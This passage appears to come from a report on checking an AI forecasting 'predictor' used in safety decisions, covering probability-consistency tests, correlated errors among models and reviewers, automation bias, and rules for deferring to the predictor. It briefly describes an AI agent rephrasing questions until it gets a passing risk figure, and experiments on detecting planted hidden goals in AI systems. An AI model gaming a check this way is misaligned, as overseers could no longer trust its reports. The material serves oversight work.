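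Anyone who bets on probabilities like these is vulnerable to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of someone who assigns 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative. That person would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the size of the guaranteed profit to score language models on ten rules of probability. If a model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the score is

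−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

The score is 0 if a and b add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the threshold the researchers chose for a failed check. The reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of these checks on questions from forecasting platforms.

A safety team would need a stricter limit. If the predictor gives a 0.8% chance of serious harm and a 98% chance of no serious harm, the score is 0.003, so the pair passes. But the second answer implies a 2% chance of harm, and the team in row 38 deploys only if that chance is below 1%. The team should count a check as failed whenever the two answers would lead to different decisions.

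Some rules are more informative about accuracy than others. Paleka and colleagues found that models that broke the rule for conditional probabilities more (the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both) also had worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the link arises because more capable models do better on both measures.

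In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models the kind of test in the row 17 example, which a well-trained Scientist AI should pass. Each model read short records, such as an inspection log, and then separately estimated the probability of an event, of its hidden causes, and of the event given each cause. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the answers implied by its other probabilities by 0.08 log-odds on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 0.12. The least consistent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, averaged 0.37. For comparison, 3% and 6% differ by about 0.7 log-odds.

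The records determined an exact answer to every question, so Potash could measure accuracy as well. GPT-6.1 Sol was off by 0.34 log-odds on average, about four times the gap between its own answers. Even where its answers agreed to within 0.1, they were off by 0.25 on average. An error of that size would turn the 0.8% in row 38 into just over 1%.

A large gap is still a useful warning. For every model, the average error was at least twice as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that differ by 0.7 can't both be within 0.3 of the truth. But the gap doesn't show which answer is worse. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had a large gap, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the implied answer had the larger average error. So the team shouldn't automatically replace its 3%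 with 6%.

### Consistent and wrong

A predictor that answers 50% to everything passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a similar system for questions with three possible answers. It always gives a probability of 1/3 that an answer is right and 2/3 that it is wrong, which satisfies every rule in the test but provides no information.

Forcing a good forecaster to be consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate either. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of reconciling forecasts from GPT-5.1. Two methods removed every inconsistency the researchers measured. One moved the forecasts to a nearby consistent set and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. The other asked a language model with no special training to reconcile them and made the score 4.0% worse. The most accurate method,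 which used a model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast, improved the score by 9.3% but left some inconsistencies.

Consistency checks have a more basic limit for a predictor like Scientist AI, because an exact Bayesian posterior passes all of them, whatever prior it started from. The checks can therefore reveal a computing gap, and sometimes a meaning gap if the predictor interprets two wordings differently, but not an evidence gap.

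The team should ask the related questions in separate conversations. A language model that can see its earlier answers may adjust later ones to match, so Filbry and colleagues treat consistency within one conversation as the weaker test.

### When a second opinion adds little

To find an evidence gap, the team needs an *independent cross-check*, a second source whose errors have different causes from the predictor's. Another source that is just as accurate may not be enough, because its errors could have the same causes.

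Consider two reviewers who each miss 10% of serious faults. If p is the chance that one reviewer misses a fault and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

p² + rp(1 − p).

With independent misses, this is 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1% + 0.5 × 9%, or 5.5%.

The difference can change a decision. Suppose 20% of new systems have a serious fault, and both reviewers always pass a sound system. After one reviewer passes a system, the chance that it has a serious fault is 2.4%. After both pass it, the chance is 0.25% if their misses are independent and 1.4% if the correlation is 0.5. A team with a 1% limit would release the system only if the misses were independent.

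Averaging several forecasts has the same limit as asking many questions about one system. If k equally accurate sources have a correlation of r between their errors, their average is only as accurate as that of n independent sources. This n is the *effective number of sources*:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

As k grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 3 sources | 10 sources | Ceiling |
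|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler's 1985 paper, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, shows how correlation between sources' errors limits the information they provide together. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand sources provide less information than two independent ones.

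*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) estimates that combining many groups' models for forecasting COVID-19 in the United States reduced the error by 34%, and would have reduced it by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. Many of the models belonged to a few families whose members made nearly the same errors.

Correlation measures whether two sources' errors rise and fall together from one question to the next, so it misses a constant error that both share. If two forecasters are both 10 points too low on every question, and their remaining errors are independent, the correlation is zero. The team should therefore check each source's average error in a region as well as the correlation.

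A less accurate source can be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors are less correlated with the predictor's. Suppose the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. A second model is equally accurate, and its errors have a correlation of 0.77 with the predictor's. A panel of experts has errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, but their correlation with the predictor's is only 0.2. Averaging the two models reduces the standard deviation to 9.4 points. Combining the predictor with the panel reduces it to 9.0 if the panel gets about a quarter of the weight, but only to 9.8 if the weights are equal, so the team has to know roughly how accurate the panel is to get the benefit.

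### Programs written by separate people

Engineers have long hoped that people working separately would make independent errors. If several teams write the same program without talking to each other, a majority vote among the programs should override any one team's mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 cases. Instead, this happened on 1,255 cases, and on two of them eight versions failed.

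The students had all worked from the same specification and tended to go wrong on the same difficult inputs, although they hadn't copied each other. Two groups asked to assess the pooled learner could also make the same mistakes, even if they never meet.

### How much language models' errors overlap

The largest study of language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

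Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. This makes it harder for a team to check a very good predictor against another very good model.

Kim and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers. A model tended to overrate weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The team could have this problem if it used one model to check another's safety report.

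These agreement rates can't go into the formula for the effective number of sources. They are also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, where two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked 18 language models whether news headlines were genuine or altered, and compared their answers with those people had given for the same headlines in an earlier experiment. They measured overlap in mistakes with the *Q-statistic*, which is 0 if two sources' mistakes are independent and 1 if at least one source is never right where the other is wrong. The average was 0.855 among models, 0.387 among people, and 0.548 in mixed groups.

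A Q-statistic is larger than the corresponding correlation. For two models that are each right 61% of the time, the average in the study, a Q of 0.855 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. For two people who are each right 55% of the time, a Q of 0.387 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.20. By this rough conversion, eight models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and eight people to about 3.3.

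Averaging eight people's answers raised accuracy from 55% to 61%, while averaging eight models' answers raised it from 61% to 65%. Mixed groups that included the strongest models reached 68%. Their accuracy rose to 81% when the researchers used a method that learned whom to trust on each kind of headline. The headlines were about age, ethnicity and gender, where people's prejudices differ, so their answers may vary less on technical questions about AI.

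### The Oracle's Fingerprint

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured correlations between errors in forecasts, which are closer to what a predictor produces. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and this average barely changed when Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

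Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single noisy oracle and that their effective number is about 1.3. But 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of such models, and the formula gives 1.18 for three.

The larger problem is that Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two forecasts of the same event have the same number subtracted from them. If two perfect forecasters consider a set of events that each have a 20% chance, both will say 20% every time. Their errors will be +0.2 when an event doesn't happen and −0.8 when it does, so the correlation will be exactly 1 even though neither has made a mistake.

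If each forecaster now makes independent mistakes with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, those mistakes contribute 0.01 to the variance of its errors. Luck in the outcomes contributes 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The correlation between the forecasters' errors is then 0.16/0.17, or 0.94, even though their mistakes are independent. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't by itself show that models make the same mistakes.

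Spiro's other figures allow a rough correction. The variance of the models' errors averages about 0.16, and 77% of this, or about 0.125, is common to any two models. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. Luck in how the questions resolved can't account for more than that, because even a perfect forecaster's score includes it. Subtracting 0.084 from both variance figures leaves shared mistakes of about 0.04 out of total mistakes of about 0.08, a correlation of about 0.5. If luck accounts for less, the correlation is higher. This assumes that the models didn't know the outcomes, but it suggests that three models are worth at most about 1.5 independent ones.

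Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would later say (correlation 0.20). But both were also moving towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

This null result is weak evidence that people are unaffected, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect it reliably, but the study's margin of error implies that about 1,300 are needed. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and much more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

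A last comparison suggests the errors may have gone in the other direction. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average errors across five subjects already resembled the models', with a correlation of 0.87. The models had probably learned from the same writing as the forecasters. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28, but with only five subjects the change could easily be due to chance.

All three models are now old, and Spiro gave them no search tools. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models with search on 113 Metaculus questions. They compared the models' forecasts with each other, which avoids the problem of subtracting the same outcome from each forecast. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting differed more.

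The researchers then tried every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among the five models. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Grok was only the third most accurate on its own, yet leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points. These differences are small, the researchers give no confidence intervals, and they work for a company that builds forecasting systems. The results still fit the theory that a model adds little if it nearly duplicates another.

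### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

Two sources can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose 80% of faults are easy to find, and each of two reviewers misses 2.5% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each reviewer misses 40% of those. Within each group, their misses are independent. Each reviewer misses 10% of faults overall, but both miss the same 3.25%, over three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. The overall correlation between their misses is 0.25.

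Whether this agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-analysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. When they accounted for differences in question difficulty, the remaining correlations between models shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models were independent. The researchers had to infer each question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, they found hardly any excess correlation, but it appeared when they added more varied models for comparison. On one leaderboard, whose models came from many developers, they found some shared errors that seemed to follow the models' origins, but they couldn't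 tell whether the same was true on the other leaderboard.

They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation. They advise choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, comparing several, and investigating when the results differ.

The right baseline for a safety team depends on the decision it is making. If the team wants to estimate how many faults will get past both reviewers, it should use the 3.25%, whatever the cause. If it is considering replacing a reviewer, it should ask how much of the overlap comes from some faults being harder to find. If difficulty explains all of the overlap, another reviewer of the same skill will do no better, and the money would be better spent on a method that makes hard faults easier to find.

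### What different training can achieve

A team that builds its own predictor could train several versions and hope that they make different mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyse this approach when all the versions learn from one dataset, and find that whether it works depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from randomness in training, such as the random numbers a network starts with. If most runs on the same data would get a question right, the probability that every run gets it wrong falls rapidly with the number of runs. Cohen and colleagues prove this for a class of training methods that usually give the same result on different samples of data when the random numbers stay the same.

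Other errors come from the data. Suppose one record in 1,000, on average, describes a rare kind of fault, and the team trains five versions on the same 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that none of the records describes that fault. If none does, all five versions will probably miss it, and so would five more trained on the same records. To reduce the chance of this gap to 1%, the team needs about 4,600 records. Cohen and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the amount of data has to grow in this way, in proportion to log(1/δ), where δ is the chance of joint failure that the team will accept.

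Even 4,600 records wouldn't help with the pooled learner, because no dataset contains a record of one running. Training more versions can narrow the computing gap on row 17, but the evidence gap will remain until somebody runs an experiment.

### Choosing a check

The team has four obvious candidates, which differ mainly in what they share with the predictor.

| Check | Errors it probably shares with the predictor | Best use |
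|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Gaps and mistakes in public writing | A cheap check for slips on every row |
| A model trained on different data | Gaps in both sets of data | Rows whose evidence comes from one kind of source |
| Human experts | Assumptions in the literature that everyone reads | Unclear questions and mechanisms that nobody has considered |
| Direct experiment | Assumptions behind the test; limits of scale | Suspect rows, before the team loses the chance to reverse them |

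**Another company's model** costs little, so the team can use it on all 40 rows. Disagreements are worth investigating, but agreement on a suspect row is much less informative because both models have probably read the same speculation about pooled learners. Xu and colleagues report that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. Giving each model different evidence also helped, because the models were less likely to follow each other.

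**A model trained on different data** is better if the team chooses the difference deliberately. Much of the evidence in the suspect rows comes from people who build pooled systems, so the team could train a small model without their papers and see whether its answers change. If the predicted chance of faults spreading rises from 22% to 50%, row 17 depends heavily on the builders' papers. If it stays at 22%, those papers probably aren't the problem, though others may repeat the same assumption.

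**Human experts** ask what the team meant more reliably than a second model does. An engineer who hears "serious harm" may ask whether it includes a data leak, and so expose a meaning gap. Experts can also think of mechanisms that nobody has written down.

But experts also make errors, and their errors about AI progress have been in the same direction. In a 2026 study of what experts and superforecasters think about the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An expert who expects pooled learners to remain weak may rate them as safer than they are, because weak systems do less harm. If the predictor learned from the same experts' papers, it will make the same errors.

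The same habit could make experts too pessimistic about row 23, where faster progress might produce a better filter. The team also can't simply correct every expert forecast upwards. The Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of the event by 25 percentage points on average on Spiro's 16 technology questions from before ChatGPT, but underestimated it by 8 points on the eight from afterwards. Those samples are tiny, but the difference is a reason to measure the experts' errors on the kind of question at hand.

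**Direct experiment** comes closest to independence, because the result depends on how the system behaves and not on what anyone has written about it. If about 170 of the 1,000 copies are faulty at the end of the planted-fault experiment, the team should not conclude that faults fade, even if every forecaster says they do.

Experiments can still share the predictor's errors. If the predictor helped choose the experiment, it may have steered the team away from the conditions in which faults spread. If the test for hidden goals rests on the same mistaken assumption as the papers in the predictor's data, a clean result will seem to confirm a wrong forecast. Someone who hasn't seen the forecast should therefore design at least some of the experiments. Small experiments also can't settle the questions about scale in row 28 or serious harm in row 38.

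For most rows, another company's model is a sensible routine check. For the nine suspect rows, the team should pay for experiments where it can, and otherwise for experts who haven't seen the predictor's answers.

### Measuring the overlap on the team's own questions

Published correlations come from headlines, exam questions and world events, so the team should measure how much errors overlap on questions like its own. It could use the 60 small pooled learners from the previous section, half of which have a hidden goal planted by another group. The predictor and a panel of experts would each predict which learners have a hidden goal.

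Suppose the predictor and the panel each miss six of the 30 planted goals, and four of the missed goals are the same. If their misses were independent, they would share only about one, and an overlap of four or more would happen about once in 140 times. The correlation between their misses is about 0.58, so together they are equivalent to about 1.3 independent sources. This estimate is rough with only 30 planted goals, but it is enough to show that the panel isn't an independent cross-check.

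The team can then look at the four goals that both the predictor and the panel missed. If those goals were hard to detect by any method, the team needs a better test. If a simple experiment would have revealed them, the predictor and the panel probably share a mistaken assumption, and the team should replace the panel's check with that experiment.

Measuring how much the errors in two sources' probabilities overlap takes more care, because subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts creates a false correlation. The team can reduce it by repeating each experiment and subtracting the frequency of the result instead. In the earlier example, where events have a 20% chance and the sources make independent errors of 10 points, 50 repeats would lower the false correlation from 0.94 to 0.24. Getting it below 0.05 would take just over 300 repeats.

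## Deciding how people may use the predictor's answers

Suppose, as before, that the predictor is wrong on 2% of the 28 familiar decisions and 20% of the 12 about pooled learners, while people working alone are wrong on 10% of both. A team that always follows the predictor will make about 3.0 wrong decisions, and a team that never follows it will make 4. A team that follows it only on familiar questions will make about 1.8.

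The team should defer to the predictor most of the time, but getting good answers to familiar questions makes it harder to stop deferring on other questions. Someone who checks the familiar answers will find an error in one of every 50, and will reasonably start skipping these checks. If she does the same with pooled learners, she will miss an error in one of every five answers.

### Trust earned on other questions

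The case for deferring to an AI predictor grew much stronger in 2026, when AI systems caught up with superforecasters and one won a Metaculus tournament. A team member who overrules such a good forecaster on a hunch will usually make the decision worse. Rejecting good advice can also be deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

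But these forecasting results give little evidence about pooled learners. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged" because the systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at some that seem simpler. It also concludes that every technical safeguard has limits and that preventing some harms may require several at once. The report lists human oversight as one safeguard, but oversight adds little protection if the overseers get their opinions from the predictor.

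People may pay more attention to how often an AI fails than to where it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw them on hard ones (25 cents). These averages cover all the tasks, so they don't show whether people bid less for the kind of diagram the tool had failed on, which is the distinction a safety team needs to make.

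A consistently good record also seems to make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

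With the AI's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert followed the AI and switched sides. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 (7% of all aided estimates) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Advice can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still introduce more errors than it corrects in decisions that depend on a threshold. This matters to a safety team because every row in its register has a threshold.

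Some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway. An expert who says 27% one week could easily say 23% two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task without the AI to check. However, Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier studies in other branches of medicine that found similar rates, between 6% and 11%.

Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but the resulting estimates were 28 points from the truth on average, compared with 19 when the experts had no time limit. The experts also gave the AI more weight when they were short of time. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 without a time limit to 0.48 with one, and the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

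Training may help people resist wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, where they could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as accuracy in the practice rounds.

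Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education explains the difference, but acknowledge that their study can't prove it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which probably overstates the problem. The 45% seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, because it is based on about as many trials as the design would produce for all the easier rounds with AI advice.

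In both experiments, people could see the tissue or the aircraft for themselves. Nobody can look at a running pooled learner that way, so a safety team will have less evidence of its own for rejecting a wrong forecast.

### Missing what nobody flagged

Psychologists distinguish between *errors of commission*, in which someone follows wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, in which someone misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. Both experiments measured only errors of commission.

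Omissions may be the larger danger with a predictor, because it answers only the questions people ask. If nobody asks whether faulty copies could corrupt the backups, the register will have no row about backups, and the team may not notice the gap. One wrong answer can also cause both kinds of error. A reviewer who accepts the 3% in row 17 has followed wrong advice, and may then stop looking for other signs of a hidden goal.

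As a simple precaution, someone can list the ways a decision could go badly before anyone consults the predictor. The team can also measure how often it overlooks problems. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest controlled studies with planted errors. The team could plant a known fault in a set of practice cases and give half of the reviewers a reassuring forecast that doesn't mention it. If reviewers find the fault 70% of the time without the forecast and 50% of the time with it, the team would need a little over 90 reviews in each group to detect that difference reliably. That is a lot for one team, so several teams might share the work.

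### A biased assistant that still helped

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that even a bad assistant can improve people's forecasts. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, including the number of commercial flights operating on a given day and the dollar's value in roubles. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

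Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased one. Without a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, the reductions were 41% and 29%. When the researchers asked the biased assistant directly for its forecasts, all six were too high, by 13% to 471%. The model is now very old, but these results are a reason not to assume that people simply copy what an AI tells them.

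The benefit was uneven. The biased assistant's direct forecast for the rouble was 70% too high, and people who used it had a larger average error on that question than the control group (0.78 compared with 0.67 control-group standard deviations). A difference on one question could be due to chance, but the overall improvement doesn't rule out harm in a particular region.

The study also provides little evidence about errors that people share. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the assistants made the group's combined forecasts less accurate. But a shared error affects everyone's answer to a question at once, so the effective sample size for detecting such errors is closer to the six questions than to the 991 people.

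### Three reviewers and one predictor

In a simple model, advice can help every individual without helping the group. Suppose three reviewers each estimate a probability, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The predictor is equally accurate, and its errors are independent of theirs. A reviewer who sees the predictor's answer before deciding weights it equally with her own opinion, which is close to what the pathologists did.

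Each reviewer who does this becomes more accurate, with the standard deviation of her error falling from 10 points to 7.1. But all three estimates now include the same error from the predictor, which doesn't cancel when the team averages them. The last column shows the results in a region where the predictor is also 15 points too low.

| Who sees the predictor's answer | Standard deviation of the team's error | Bias in the team's figure if the predictor is 15 points too low |
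|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.8 points | None |
| All three, before they decide | 5.8 points | 7.5 points |
| One of the three, before deciding | 5.3 points | 2.5 points |
| All three, after fixing their own estimates; the team averages the four figures | 5.0 points | 3.75 points |

If all three reviewers see the answer first, the group is no more accurate than it was without the predictor, and it takes on half of any bias the predictor has. Adding more reviewers wouldn't reduce that share. Averaging four separate figures is best where the predictor is sound, and letting only one reviewer see the answer is safer where it may be biased.

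Real reviewers' own errors are correlated, which makes the predictor more useful. If that correlation is 0.2, the standard deviations become 6.8, 6.1, 6.1 and 5.7, while the biases don't change. Averaging four separate figures is still best, but now even the team whose reviewers all see the answer first does better than the team that never consults the predictor.

### Five rules compared

| Rule | Evidence | Cost |
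|---|---|---|
| Write down your own estimate first | Experiments with people on similar rules, and the calculation above | About 20 hours for 40 decisions |
| Show the region's test record beside each answer | Cadets responded to similar information; the public hardly did | Very little, once the tests exist |
| Give a reason to agree as well as to disagree | Weak, from a test on AI models | Minutes per decision, or more if someone checks the reason |
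| Keep some decisions free of the predictor | No direct test | More mistakes on familiar questions |
| Rotate who consults it | No direct test, but the calculation above supports it | Some planning, and discretion about the answer |

**Writing an estimate first** has the best support. The 20 hours are based on three reviewers spending ten minutes on each decision. Psychologists call a rule like this a *cognitive forcing function*, because it makes people think before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises research showing that such rules reduce over-reliance. They don't remove it, though. The pathologists had given their own estimates two weeks earlier, and the people identifying aircraft had answered moments before, yet both groups still followed wrong advice at the rates above. The team should therefore keep the first estimates and include them in the average,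 and not just ask people to think before they look.

The first estimates also allow the team to measure its own deference. If a reviewer's first estimate is I, the predictor's answer is A and her final estimate is F, the *weight of advice* is

(F − I) / (A − I).

A reviewer who moves from 9% to 5% after seeing an answer of 3% has moved 4 of the 6 points toward it, a weight of 0.67. The team can compare the average weight on familiar and suspect rows. If both are about 0.67, the reviewers are trusting the predictor just as much where they have reason to doubt it. To allow for ordinary changes of mind, reviewers should sometimes give a second estimate without seeing any answer.

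**Showing the test record** might help reviewers make this distinction. In the aircraft experiment, participants read in some trials that the aid had been extensively tested and in others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time in the first case and 4.6% in the second, while the public's rate barely differed between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). So the team may need to train people to use the record. The team should show the record for the region, such as "14 of 70 events given a 10% chance happened", and "untested" where there isn't one. An overall score beside a question about pooled learners would be misleading.

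**Requiring a reason to agree** is meant to make agreeing take as much work as disagreeing. If only people who disagree have to explain themselves, agreeing is the easiest way to finish a form. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend adding some friction at critical points for a similar reason. But people can quickly learn to write "consistent with past performance" every time. A better rule is to have the reviewer name one claim that the answer depends on, such as "the filter sees every shared lesson", and have someone else check it.

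**Keeping decisions free of the predictor** does the most harm where the predictor is most accurate. With the error rates at the start of this section, keeping four familiar decisions free adds about 0.3 wrong decisions, while keeping four pooled-learner decisions free prevents 0.4. There is still a case for keeping an occasional familiar decision free, because Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let AI do their thinking may lose the skill to do it themselves. The team will need that skill if it ever has to stop using the predictor.

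**Rotating who consults the predictor** lets a different reviewer see the answer to each question while the others don't. If the same person always had this job, she might come to feel responsible for defending the predictor. The rule fails if the reviewer who saw the answer mentions it to the others too early, so they should submit their estimates before the team discusses the question.

### Explanations are a weak remedy

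Asking the predictor to explain its answers may not help people spot bad reasoning. According to Liu and Gao's summary of the research on people, explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. The pathologists saw explanations, including pictures of the cells that the AI had detected, and still made the 38 harmful changes. Since no group worked without explanations, the study can't show whether the explanations helped or made things worse.

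An explanation for row 17 might be that merging many copies dilutes a fault in any one of them. This sounds sensible, but checking it requires an experiment. A reviewer who reads it before making her own estimate may well find it hard to think of the opposite theory, that merging spreads faults. The team should show explanations only after reviewers have written their estimates, and should split each explanation into separate, testable claims.

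### When AI agents consult the predictor

By late 2026, the user of a predictor may well be another AI. For example, a team might have an agent prepare its safety reports and ask the predictor hundreds of questions in the process. The agent can still defer too much to the predictor, even though it doesn't get tired or rush to finish.

Liu and Gao tested this with language models that look for security flaws in computer code. They gave each model a function, from either before or after programmers had fixed a flaw in it, and notes from a *static analyser*, a program that inspects code without running it. Some of the notes were false, giving either a *false assurance* that a missing safety check was present or a *false alarm* that an existing check was missing. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations from four developers.

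False assurances did much more damage than false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same operations, they significantly reduced the share of real flaws found in five of the 11 configurations, by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, cleared more of the repaired functions with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%), apparently because the alarm made it look for the check and find it.

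The models could often have caught the false assurances. During its audits, deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers about false alarms but only 28% of its answers about false assurances. An auditor has reason to look for a check when told it is missing, and to look elsewhere when told it is present. But when the researchers asked the model to check each claim in a separate step, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

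Several obvious remedies did little. When the notes gave false assurances, having deepseek-chat judge the code before reading them raised its accuracy by only about 5 points. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note didn't help. Relabelling assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but on new code the gain was only 7 points and not statistically significant. Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note, which is similar to requiring a reason to agree, raised accuracy by 11 points, but this gain wasn't significant either.

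The most successful method checked every claim in a separate call, then showed the auditor which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could have been chance. The study didn't include the leading American models, and most of the models it tested ran with reasoning turned off, so stronger agents may do better.

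An agent may accept a forecast of low risk without looking further because it is reassuring. The agent in the study could at least compare each note with the code, but an agent can't settle whether pooling spreads faults by reading anything available to it. The team should therefore have a separate process check the claims behind each reassuring answer and send any it can't check to a person.

Agents also need a limit on how often they can ask the predictor. In an earlier example, ten wordings of one question gave answers between 3% and 8%. An agent that needs a figure below 5% to finish its task could rephrase the question until it gets one, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. Someone should fix the wording in advance, and software should record every query, including those whose answers the agent didn't use.

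### Rules for the 12 decisions

The team can now set rules for each pooled-learner row, based on how suspect the answer is and whether the decision is reversible. An answer is *reassuring* if it favours going ahead. In row 38 that is a low probability of harm, but in row 23 it is a high probability that the filter works.

| Rows | Position | How the team may use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 33, 35 | Clear | Follow it, and check a sample of such answers later |
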